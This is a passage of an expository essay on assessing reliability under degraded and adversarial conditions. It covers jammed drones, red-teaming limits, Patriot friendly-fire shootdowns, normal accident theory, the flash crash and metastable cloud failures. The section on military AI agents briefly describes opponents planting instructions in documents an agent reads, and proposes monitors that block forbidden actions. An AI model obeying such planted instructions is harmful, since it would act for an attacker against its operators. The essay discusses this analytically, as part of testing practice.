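How much this matters depends on how much the failure rates differ. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), changing the balance between two sets of reading questions noticeably changed the reliability of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It hardly affected the reliability of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which did about equally well on both sets. Similarly, a drone that flew as well with jamming as without it would have the same failure rate in every row of the table.

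In their 2020 study, Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much evidence carries over when a car moves to a new city. Suppose it has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, starting from the same 90 per cent confidence. If its makers are certain that a second city is no more dangerous, it needs no further testing there. It needs about 19 million more miles if they are 99 per cent confident, and about 170 million if they are 80 per cent confident, because miles driven in the first city don't show whether the second is more dangerous.

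If that confidence is 10 per cent or lower, these assumptions support no confidence in the car's safety in the second city, however far it has driven in either. A move from calm to jammed airspace is closer to this last case, since few engineers would expect jamming to make no difference, and they would need separate evidence about jamming.

A long record without failures can be a reason for suspicion. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, allowed for doubt about whether each trial is independent of the last. In their example, the confidence an assessor can defend rises at first as the system runs without failure, but eventually falls towards zero. A machine that fails often in bad conditions can run for a long time without failing if good conditions persist, and a very long run without failures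 makes this explanation more plausible.

They also found that an apparently conservative calculation may be too optimistic when records are vague, such as when a car's log shows that its safety monitor made a mistake but not whether the monitor raised a false alarm or missed a hazard.

### When an opponent chooses the conditions

A failure rate is an average that weights each condition by how often it occurs. If an opponent can create the conditions, only the worst one matters, however rare it was in the past. When the opponent always jams, the bottom row of the table gives the failure rate.

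Even that 5 per cent may be an average. Suppose testers try 20 jamming patterns equally often. One pattern might defeat the drone every time and the other 19 never, in which case an opponent who discovers it will succeed on every mission. Or each pattern might work one time in twenty, at random. No pattern is then better than another, but an opponent who can jam 14 missions still has a better than even chance of at least one success. Testers must repeat each pattern to tell these cases apart, as with the two programs that each complete 80 of 100 tasks.

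The relevant worst case is the worst that a particular opponent can bring about. Assuming the worst about everything would be too pessimistic, because real opponents have limited money, skill and equipment. A powerful jammer also reveals its own position and can disrupt its owner's radios. Jamming, unlike bad weather, will become more common if opponents learn that it works, so the past share of jammed missions is a poor guide to the future share.

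Designers sometimes have to trade protection from a system's own faults against protection from an enemy. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. Defending against an enemy usually depends on sophisticated technology, whereas guarding against the system's own faults calls for a simple, conservative design.

### What stress tests and red teams can show

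In stress testing, engineers deliberately create harsh conditions, and in red-teaming, people play the opponent. Both are efficient ways to find weaknesses. If only 0.1 per cent of missions are normally jammed, a tester who samples missions at random must fly about 60,000 to include 60 jammed ones, while a stress tester can fly 60 missions and jam them all. A single failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the weakness exists.

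Passing a stress test is weak evidence that software is dependable. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will normally hold 50, so an engineer can test it above its expected load and infer that it is safe at lower loads. Software often has no such scale of stress, because it fails on particular combinations of events. A program that survives a flood of messages may crash on a single unusual one. Littlewood and Strigini therefore considered stress testing software more useful for finding bugs than for measuring dependability.

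*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gaps in the testing of driverless cars on selected dangerous scenarios. Testers have no sound rule for when to stop, and even after covering every scenario on their list, they do not know how much risk remains. Most of these tests take place in simulators, and the differences between simulators and real roads add to the uncertainty.

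Finding more bugs also does not necessarily make a system safer. In a study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. In Zhao's illustrative calculation, removing a hundred of these faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. This is a good reason to concentrate on common faults when failures happen by chance, but not when an opponent can reproduce the conditions that trigger a rare one.

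The rule of three does not apply to red-teaming either. If a red team tries 300 attacks and all of them fail, the owner cannot conclude that the next attack has less than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. The 300 attempts are not a random sample of what opponents will try, and an opponent may know a technique that the team did not. The owner has learned only that a team with certain skills, equipment and time found no way in.

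### Testing military AI

Armed forces face all of these problems at once, and recent AI systems add others. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) criticise the nine-level scale that the US Department of Defense and other agencies use to rate new technology. An AI system can reach level seven, which requires a prototype to work in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. For example, a program that recognises targets well in clear weather may fail in fog or against camouflage designed to fool it.

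*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent review. It covers AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own tools and sources, and may remember earlier work. Richard and colleagues extracted 240 test practices from public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them that hold less well for agents. They also interviewed about a dozen experts, but they ran no experiments and did not measure how often agents fail. The gaps they found are in the published reasoning, and secret programmes may have better methods.

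One assumption behind testing is that testers can specify the inputs in advance. An agent that tracks ships, for instance, may choose which ships and sensors to query. If testers simulate bad weather and the agent consults different sources, both the conditions and the agent's information have changed, and testers cannot easily tell which affected the result. An opponent can also plant instructions in a document that the agent will read. The document may pass every format check and still change what the agent does.

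Testers also usually assume that repeated trials are independent samples from a stable process, as the rule of three requires. An agent's early choices affect its later ones, so small initial differences can lead to quite different plans. Two headquarters that give the same planning agent the same problem may receive different options even if neither has made a mistake. If the agent also carries memories from one trial to the next, errors may cluster, and 300 trials may provide much less information than 300 independent ones.

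Evidence also goes out of date. Browne and Bailey warn that retraining or gradual drift can make a system that was ready for use "un-ready". The calculation about the two cities also applies to two versions of a car's software. To be even 80 per cent confident that an update has done no harm, the makers need about 170 million more test miles. Driving that far may take longer than the interval between updates.

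Richard and colleagues add that an agent's behaviour can change without a software update, because its memory has changed. In their example, the agent mixes its own inferences with observations in the picture of the situation that one officer hands over to another. The software version is the same as when it was tested, so nothing in the usual procedure prompts another test.

They conclude that published methods cannot support broad claims about how such systems will behave, but that narrower claims may be possible as methods mature. Testers could approve an agent for one role under stated conditions, measure how much its behaviour varies between runs, and have a separate program block forbidden actions. They could also keep a frozen copy of the tested agent, give it a sample of the working agent's inputs, and check whether the two have begun to respond differently. Approval would lapse under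 conditions set in advance.

Each of these measures requires someone to state the intended conditions. For a driverless car, engineers can list the road types, speeds and weather fairly easily. Richard and colleagues expect this to be much harder in war, where an opponent can deliberately create conditions that the testers left off their list.

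## Accident investigations and the theory of normal accidents

An accident is often the first sign of a dangerous combination of conditions that testers did not test. Perrow, the sociologist who introduced the terms "interactive complexity" and "tight coupling", argued that systems with both properties will have such accidents however carefully people design and run them. He called these "normal accidents" because they come from the nature of the system, though they may be very rare.

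### Perrow's argument

Normal accident theory starts from the fact that parts break and people make mistakes. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that the software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing has sometimes cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even at the lowest of these rates it would contain about 2,000 errors.

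Perrow's second premise is that small failures can combine in ways nobody planned for. Two faults in seemingly unrelated parts may together have an effect that neither would have alone. He described the essence of a normal accident as "the interaction of multiple failures that are not in a direct operational sequence". Designers can guard against each failure they think of, but they cannot list all the combinations.

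Complexity also makes it harder for operators to see what has gone wrong. When an oxygen tank exploded on the Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970, the astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt, yet they and ground control took 17 minutes to find the source of the strange instrument readings. Such a delay may do little harm in a system with plenty of slack, but in a tightly coupled one the failure has usually spread by the time anyone understands it.

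Better management is only a partial remedy, because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of organisation. Tight coupling requires central authority, since small mishaps escalate quickly, while complexity requires decisions by people on the spot, who understand how their part of the system works (Ding, 2024, *Machine Failing*). Perrow thought no organisation could fully satisfy both demands.

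The textbook example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve in their pipework closed, and a repair tag for other equipment covered the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

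Perrow's conclusion that such accidents are inevitable does not set complex systems apart from simple ones, because any machine that can fail will fail eventually. The chance of an accident within a given period depends on the rate. If a plant has one chance in 10,000 of a serious accident each year, 100 such plants running for 50 years have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the figure is 0.5 per cent. The more important claim is that nobody can reliably calculate the rate in advance, because the calculation would have to include combinations that nobody has thought of.

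Scharre adds that complex autonomous systems may behave predictably and safely in most conditions while their operators remain unsure where those conditions end, so it is a mistake to call them unpredictable without qualification. For example, when eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers failed as they crossed the international date line. Testers had not discovered that crossing the line would affect the software this way.

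### Adding an opponent

Everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, but a military system has an enemy who wants it to fail. Scharre names six ways this adds to the risk of normal accidents.

Incomplete information and lack of time make a system harder to understand when something goes wrong. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missile launches after its satellites picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Soviet leaders had a hotline to the United States, but they could have learned nothing from a denial, because an attacker would also deny the attack. They would have had only minutes to respond if the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had not judged the warning to be false.

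The systems of opposing sides also interact, and neither side can test this interaction beforehand because neither will share its software.

The other three are deliberate. A hacker breaks into the system, as two researchers did in 2015 when they took remote control of a car's transmission, steering and brakes. A spoofer sends the software false data without altering it. Someone who uses "behavioural hacking" learns what the system does in a certain situation and then creates that situation, as the thief does by jamming the port drone's radio link, knowing that the drone will turn for home.

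Behavioural hacking makes a drone's predictability a weakness, because the owner and the thief both want to know exactly what it will do when the link drops. If the designer made the drone choose at random among several responses, it would be harder to steal but also harder for the owner to manage.

Scharre also separates the chance of a failure from the damage it does, which depends on how fast the system acts and how long a person takes to stop it. He compares two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, searching for any radar to dive into. If the same flaw made both mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have much more time and space in which to find a wrong target. A drone that could fire several missiles without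 approval might keep firing until it had none left. Identical copies of the drone would share the flaw, so a whole fleet could fail in the same way, whereas thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

Most of the weapons this argument concerns did not exist in 2016, so the argument rests largely on analogy. The main evidence from combat comes from the Patriot, an American air-defence system.

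### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot's radar and computer track incoming objects and classify them as aircraft or as particular kinds of missile. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, considers Safeguard's level of automation unsuitable for the Patriot's lower, more crowded airspace, where objects are much easier to confuse.

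In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the aircraft around them.

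Their remaining safeguard was "identification friend or foe" (IFF), in which a radar unit sends a coded radio signal and friendly aircraft reply automatically. All coalition aircraft used an unencrypted form of IFF, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it, perhaps because of the missing communications equipment. The battery could still send the encrypted signal, but the inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not show up in the cockpit.

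The Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, by several features, including their flight path and the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and were trained to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard the Tornado. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

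The British findings show that the three failures Scharre counts as independent (the computer's classification, the IFF and the human check) were linked. The missing IFF reply was one reason for the wrong classification, and the crew had little information besides the classification and the missing reply. If a missing reply always leads to the wrong classification, and the crew always believe the screen, the three checks protect an aircraft no better than one.

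A day or two later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the battery and destroyed the radar, but nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders also told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready", which was meant to give commanders a second look. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Electromagnetic interference had probably created the false track, and Ding notes that Patriot radars can produce such "ghost tracks" when they operate close together and follow the same aircraft. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. Its missile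 hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

The reason the missile hit that aircraft is still unclear. Scharre reports that its onboard seeker may simply have found the F/A-18 nearby. Hawley's earlier account, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), states that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile, which would be a different failure. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, found that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

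The second shootdown fits Perrow's theory well. The launcher worked as designed, and the order made sense to the officer who gave it. But because launchers had been put on standby as a precaution, the order to get ready caused the launcher to fire.

The first is harder to call unforeseeable. The Defense Science Board wrote that the poor performance of IFF was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had revealed it. Operational tests had also shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. According to Hawley, developers did not fully fix this, and operators did not learn about it in training. He had urged caution about the automatic mode in 1992, and he later called the shootdowns "incidents waiting to happen". He could foresee the kind of accident, but not which aircraft the Patriot would hit or what sequence of events would lead to it.

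Investigators also disagreed about blame. A December 2004 newspaper report, reprinted in the AI Incident Database, attributed the F/A-18's loss to operators at two Patriot batteries, citing a military investigation. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he did not stop the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

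### Two shootdowns in 11 engagements or 41,000 flights

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the campaign, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of the engagements, which the Army considered unacceptable. The Defense Science Board instead emphasised the number of chances to make a mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and about 60 Patriot units were in the field, so there may have been millions of times when a unit could have observed a friendly aircraft.

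Two losses in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, which is the figure a pilot deciding whether to fly would want. If every unit could have observed every flight, there were 2.46 million opportunities for a fatal mistake, and the Patriot made about one per 1.2 million. A commander who has just seen a Patriot fire would want to know whether its target was hostile, and in this campaign it was not in 2 of 11 cases.

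The 18 per cent depends heavily on how few missiles Iraq fired. There were more than 4,500 friendly flights for each enemy missile, so even a very low error rate could produce a large share of wrong engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the same Patriots had still shot down two friendly aircraft, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent. To keep it below 1 per cent with only nine real missiles, the Patriots would have needed to make fewer than one fatal mistake in 450,000 flights. The Defense Science Board similarly argued that the Patriot's largely automatic operation would be needed in a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft.

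Both figures also rest on only two events. If engagements were independent, two in 11 would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 2 and 52 per cent. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent, by including the F-16's attack on the Patriot radar.

### Friendly fire since 2024

On 22 December 2024 the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and nearly hit another, but nobody died. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) made the inquiry public a year later. In the Navy's summary, which SeaWaves reprinted, investigators blamed a lack of training between the cruiser and the rest of its group, of cohesion across the group, and of "forceful backup" aboard the ship.

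Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigators also found technical problems. The data network that connected ships and aircraft had performed badly for weeks, with regular outages. The IFF system had failed repeatedly, and the group had done almost nothing about it. The cruiser had arrived only four days before the shootdown. Houthi forces had tried to attack the Navy in those waters more than 200 times since October 2023.

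As in 2003, crews under threat of attack were working with poor communications and a known IFF problem. This is evidence that hostile conditions can expose weaknesses that an organisation has tolerated. It is weaker evidence for Perrow's theory, because the Navy's main findings concern training and teamwork, which an organisation can improve.

Later cases have so far added little to what is known about causes. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, early in the Iran war, but does not say why. Another American aircraft brought down the F-16 in the headline on 4 December 2026, and the military is still investigating.

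### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets are a clearer case of competing programs affecting one another. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. Scharre uses this fall as an example of how autonomous systems may behave when rivals operate them.

The first official explanation came from a report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An automated program took 20 minutes to carry out a large sale that would normally have taken several hours, because nobody had set it to take price or time into account. It interacted with the programs of high-frequency traders, which buy and sell far faster than people can, and prices collapsed.

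The size of such a crash is hard to predict because it depends heavily on how strongly automated trading programs react to falling prices. Suppose, as a simplification, that each 1 per cent fall triggers automated sales that lower the price by another 0.8 per cent. An initial fall of 1 per cent then grows to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, which adds up to 5 per cent. If the response is 0.9 per cent instead, the total is 10 per cent. No firm can work out the combined reaction beforehand, because its competitors keep their programs secret.

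In April 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market. A senior official at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for the order imbalance that helped cause the crash. But independent researchers have pointed to a combination of causes.

The two official accounts could both be true, but they differ on how soon such a crash could happen again. If programs reacted to one another by accident, the market had entered degraded conditions, and the same combination might not occur again for years. If a trader deliberately exploited other programs' reactions, the conditions were adversarial, and he could try again the next day. Scharre concludes only that automated trading at least made the crash worse and that manipulation may have contributed.

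Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast. The pause loosens the coupling by giving people time to react. On one day in August 2015 the breakers tripped more than 1,000 times. Scharre points out that wars have no regulator who can pause them.

### Rival explanations

High reliability researchers argue that organisations can escape Perrow's dilemma. According to Ding, they found that some organisations run hazardous technology safely by deferring to expertise, learning from failures and moving authority between the centre and the front line as needed. Their military examples include American nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines, which have excellent safety records despite their complex and interdependent technology.

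These records show that complexity and tight coupling need not lead to frequent accidents. They are less informative about combat, because in many of the military operations that researchers studied, safety did not have to compete with other goals. Letting experienced crews depart from procedure is also not always an advantage. The commander of the destroyer *John S. McCain* had become used to running its steering system in backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of its automated functions. Backup mode removed built-in safeguards, and its use contributed to a collision in 2017 that killed ten sailors.

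Dulac, Marais and Leveson raise a different objection, that complexity and coupling are partly choices. Perrow allowed that people could "radically redesign" dangerous systems, but their example of air traffic control suggests that ordinary design decisions can be enough. The last step of the F/A-18 shootdown also supports their point that working parts can interact unsafely, since the launcher worked as its designers intended.

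Ding thinks both Perrow and the high reliability school start their explanations too late, after a system has entered service. He looks at how armed forces buy and develop software. The US military has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which contractors specify, design, build and test a system in sequence. Its operators can try it only near the end, when major changes are slow and expensive. As a result, displays may be confusing, dangers an experienced operator would have noticed may stay hidden, and known dangers may go uncorrected.

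One of his examples is an earlier failure, in the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot did not intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. A timing error in the Patriot's software made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The accident happened because the developers had misjudged how soldiers would use the machine, not because of a mysterious interaction.

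Ding makes a similar argument about the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. The display had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s without success.

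Another explanation is closer to Perrow's. Aegis may have automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American aircraft coming in to land. Crew members who asked for the old number would then have seen a descending aircraft. Some accounts call this a freak occurrence, but Ding argues that the designers should have foreseen the danger of automatic renumbering and at least provided an alert.

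The two sides differ over who must be surprised for an interaction to count as unforeseen. An interaction that baffles a crew may be one a designer could have anticipated or an engineer had already warned about. If so, a better design process could have prevented the accident, so it was not inevitable. A defender of Perrow could answer that large projects receive many warnings, and that the important one is easier to identify after the accident. The Patriot cases support both positions. The misclassification and IFF problems were already known, but Ding accepts that the false track in the F/A-18 case would have been difficult to discover during development.

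Ding also includes a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force planned 2,627 flights with software whose developers worked closely with its users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the developers made several fixes within 12 hours. This suggests that such methods help when conditions change quickly, though Ding acknowledges that this was a single operation lasting 17 days, in which mistakes carried less risk than in air defence.

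### What studies of failures cannot show

Most of these arguments rest on cases chosen because something went wrong. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 military systems used the waterfall process and 100 used newer methods, and that 1 per cent of each group has a serious accident. Nine of the ten accidents will involve waterfall software, although the process made no difference. An investigator who studied only those ten could easily conclude that the waterfall process was to blame. The same mistake is possible with complexity, since most modern weapons are complex whether or not they have accidents.

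Studies of organisations chosen for their excellent records have the opposite problem. Because these studies don't include comparable organisations that did badly, researchers cannot tell whether deference to expertise kept the carriers safe or is just as common in organisations with worse records.

Once investigators know that an aircraft was shot down, they can find many conditions that contributed, but most of those conditions were also present when nothing happened. In 2003 thousands of coalition flights passed safely through airspace where Patriot crews had the same training and much the same software. It is also easy to call any large system complex and tightly coupled after it has failed. Scharre counts the space shuttle disasters as normal accidents, although he traces them to faulty seals and falling foam. He also includes the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, in which one earthquake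 and its tsunami knocked out both grid power and 12 of 13 backup generators. If the theory covers a faulty seal and a common-cause failure as well as a chain of obscure interactions, it is hard to say what kind of disaster would count against it.

Individual cases are useful for showing how an accident can happen. One shootdown proves that an IFF failure, a wrong classification and human approval can occur together, but it cannot show how often they do or whether a simpler system would have done better.

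Accident rates are more useful for that purpose because they include the uneventful flights. Airliners are much safer than in the early jet age, even though they carry far more automation, and Scharre accepts that autopilots contributed to the improvement. This is strong evidence against the idea that added complexity always leads to more accidents, and it is consistent with Alderson and Doyle's view that much of an aircraft's complexity is there to protect it. Perrow's claim that some accidents will always remain could still be true, but it matters less as the accident rate falls.

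The trend does not isolate the effect of complexity, because engines, pilot training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. It also comes mostly from flights on which the instruments worked and nobody was trying to interfere with them. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disengaged and the crew lost control of an aircraft that could still fly. Ding doubts that lessons from civil aviation, where safety comes first, apply to military operations that must balance safety against other aims.

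To test Perrow's theory more fairly, researchers would rate systems for complexity and coupling before looking at their accidents, then compare accident rates in calm and hostile conditions. For the Patriot, they would study the friendly aircraft it correctly left alone, including those that flew with a broken IFF or near interfering radars, as closely as the two it shot down.

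## Large computing systems under overload

Computing outages are in some ways easier to study than accidents. They are far more common than Patriot shootdowns, and computers log much of what happens before they fail. Engineers can also rebuild part of a failed system, change one condition and see whether it fails again. The systems discussed here consist of many connected computers that divide up the work and recover from most faults without a person directing each step.

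Most of the evidence concerns degraded conditions, not adversarial ones. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), a trade-press review, attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than cyberattacks.

### How a retry storm works

Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Other work on the same machine then cuts its capacity to 600. Requests pile up, and the programs that sent them stop waiting and send them again. If every request goes out twice, the load becomes 1,400 a second. When the other work ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the server remains overloaded, even though its users are still making only 700 new requests a second.

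A metastable failure is a collapse that continues after its trigger has gone, because the system's own reactions sustain it. One example is a retry storm, in which senders react by resending requests. Much of the server's work then goes into answering requests whose senders have stopped waiting or already have an answer. This example comes from the slides for Huang, Magnusson and colleagues' *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), the main survey of such collapses.

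A short dip in capacity does no lasting harm. In this example, 100 more requests arrive each second than the server can answer. If capacity returns after ten seconds, 1,000 requests are waiting, and the server can clear them in just over three seconds. After 18 seconds, 1,800 are waiting, and a new request will take three seconds to reach the front of the queue. If senders wait only three seconds before resending, the repeated requests soon make the queue grow much faster.

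Huang and colleagues call a system "stable" if its normal load is low enough that it always recovers once the trigger is gone, and "vulnerable" if a large enough trigger could cause a lasting collapse. The boundary is the system's capacity divided by the largest factor by which its reactions can multiply the load. If senders retry only once, the load can at most double, so a server with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second is stable below 500. With two retries the limit is 333, and with unlimited retries no load is safe. At 700 requests a second, the server is vulnerable even while it is working perfectly.

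Operators choose to run vulnerable systems because they are cheaper. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support a service that receives 3,000 if a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90 per cent of them. If the cache loses its contents, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. The database then answers too late for the cache to store the results, so the cache stays empty. Like Carlson and Doyle's firebreaks, the cache improves performance on ordinary days but leaves the system severely vulnerable to a rarer event.

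### How common metastable failures are

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, then added one from inside Twitter, where some of them worked. The 22 failures occurred at 11 organisations and included at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud-computing business in a decade. The failures most commonly lasted between four and ten hours, and one lasted over three days. Retries sustained more than half of them. About 45 per cent of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or dormant bugs, and about 35 per cent of the failures involved a surge in load.

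The 21 failures are about 3.5 per cent of the reports searched, while 4 of 15 is 27 per cent. Metastable failures therefore appear to be rare in general but common among the worst outages. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) also describes them this way. Both percentages are rough, because many incident reports leave out the details needed to recognise such a failure, and Huang and colleagues marked several of their cases as only plausible. Companies may also explain their largest outages more fully, which would make the cause easier to identify.

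Some repairs made later failures worse. In 2014, storage servers in Amazon's SimpleDB database lost contact with an overloaded service that they had to check in with regularly. They retried several times and then stopped handling requests. Engineers blamed the difficult recovery on the servers stopping too soon, and decided that servers should keep retrying. Huang and colleagues point out that unlimited retries can put much more load on a struggling service. About a year later, storage servers in another Amazon database, DynamoDB, kept retrying, and a metastable failure followed. After an outage at Spotify in 2013, engineers added detailed logging of failed requests to help find the cause. In the next outage, the logging made every retry use more resources.

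These cases are good examples of the spiral of complexity that Alderson and Doyle described, in which protection against one failure contributes to another. They don't show how often this happens, because repairs that worked would not appear in a collection of failures.

### Small differences near the tipping point

Huang and colleagues studied the threshold directly by running MongoDB, a database, on three servers. A test program made about 6,200 successful requests a second, waited three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. They then briefly restricted the main server's processor.

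| Processor capacity removed | Duration | Normal requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Collapsed |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the second test, retries pushed the load to about 20,000 requests a second, and the number that succeeded fell by about 90 per cent, to 600. The database had not recovered when the test ended, more than seven minutes after the processor returned to full speed.

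An engineer with these results can say that the database is vulnerable at 6,200 requests a second and that reducing the load would help. Predicting whether a particular disturbance will bring it down is much harder, because a difference of one second or two percentage points can decide the outcome. An opponent who can slow the server for thirty seconds instead of ten does not need such precision, because the disturbance will comfortably pass the threshold and the retries will then keep the database down without further effort.

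Whether a system works depends on its recent history as well as its current load. Twitter's engineers deliberately raised the load on one service during a busy day until requests began to fail, then cut it in stages. The success rate was still falling when the load was more than 20 per cent below its level shortly before the failures, and the service recovered only when they restarted it. A backlog had filled the computers' memory, and clearing unused data from memory slowed everything else. One copy of such a service can therefore work while another fails under the same load, much as identical conditions led to different outcomes in the laboratory communities of bacteria.

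Amazon has tried to find these thresholds before an outage occurs. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that can answer ten requests a second and normally receives five. Senders wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. The load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returns to five. The server is still stuck half an hour later if its queue has room for 150 requests, but it recovers if the queue has room for only 35.

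A longer queue sustains the collapse here, although it looks safer because it turns fewer requests away. This is probably because the server spends most of its time on requests that nobody is waiting for. The last request in a full queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, but its sender gives up after 5. In a full queue of 35, the last request waits only 3.5 seconds.

This server would pass a test for small disturbances, such as May's criterion, because it normally runs at half its capacity and quickly clears a short queue. But it also has a dangerous second state, with a long queue and many retries, that only a large disturbance can push it into. Isaacs and colleagues say engineers cannot find such states by testing alone, because there are too many combinations of settings and patterns of requests. They use a mathematical model to search the combinations in seconds, check the suspicious ones in simulations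 that take minutes, and then spend hours running a stripped-down service on real equipment. They test the actual service with only the most dangerous settings.

In the example, the model predicted a tipping point at about 40 requests in the queue and 30 waiting for a retry. After the surge, the share of requests that were retries was 20 per cent higher on real equipment than in the simulation, and the researchers had not yet found out why. They had simulated at most three connected services. They consider the models of little practical value until a test of the actual service confirms the result.

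Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work for Amazon, also partly support the rival view that added complexity makes behaviour steadier. They write that retries, queues, health checks and similar mechanisms prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. They give no figures, but the claim is plausible, since a retry usually hides a brief fault from the user. Retries help when a few requests fail for unrelated reasons, but do harm when many fail at once because the server is overloaded.

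### Parts that destabilise one another

Huang and colleagues hold that no specific bug is the root cause of a metastable failure. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) reply in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that there is a fault, but it lies in how the parts interact. Each part would return to normal after a shock if left alone, but as it recovers it disturbs another part, and these disturbances form a loop.

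One case comes from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Active servers sent it regular signals, known as heartbeats. If a server's heartbeat failed to arrive, the manager put that server to sleep and woke another. One day several servers crashed, and the others became too busy to send heartbeats on time. The manager put these busy servers to sleep at once, but their replacements took longer to start. By the time the replacements were awake, too few servers were active, so the replacements became overloaded and missed their own heartbeats. The number of active servers kept rising and falling, even after the crashed ones had recovered.

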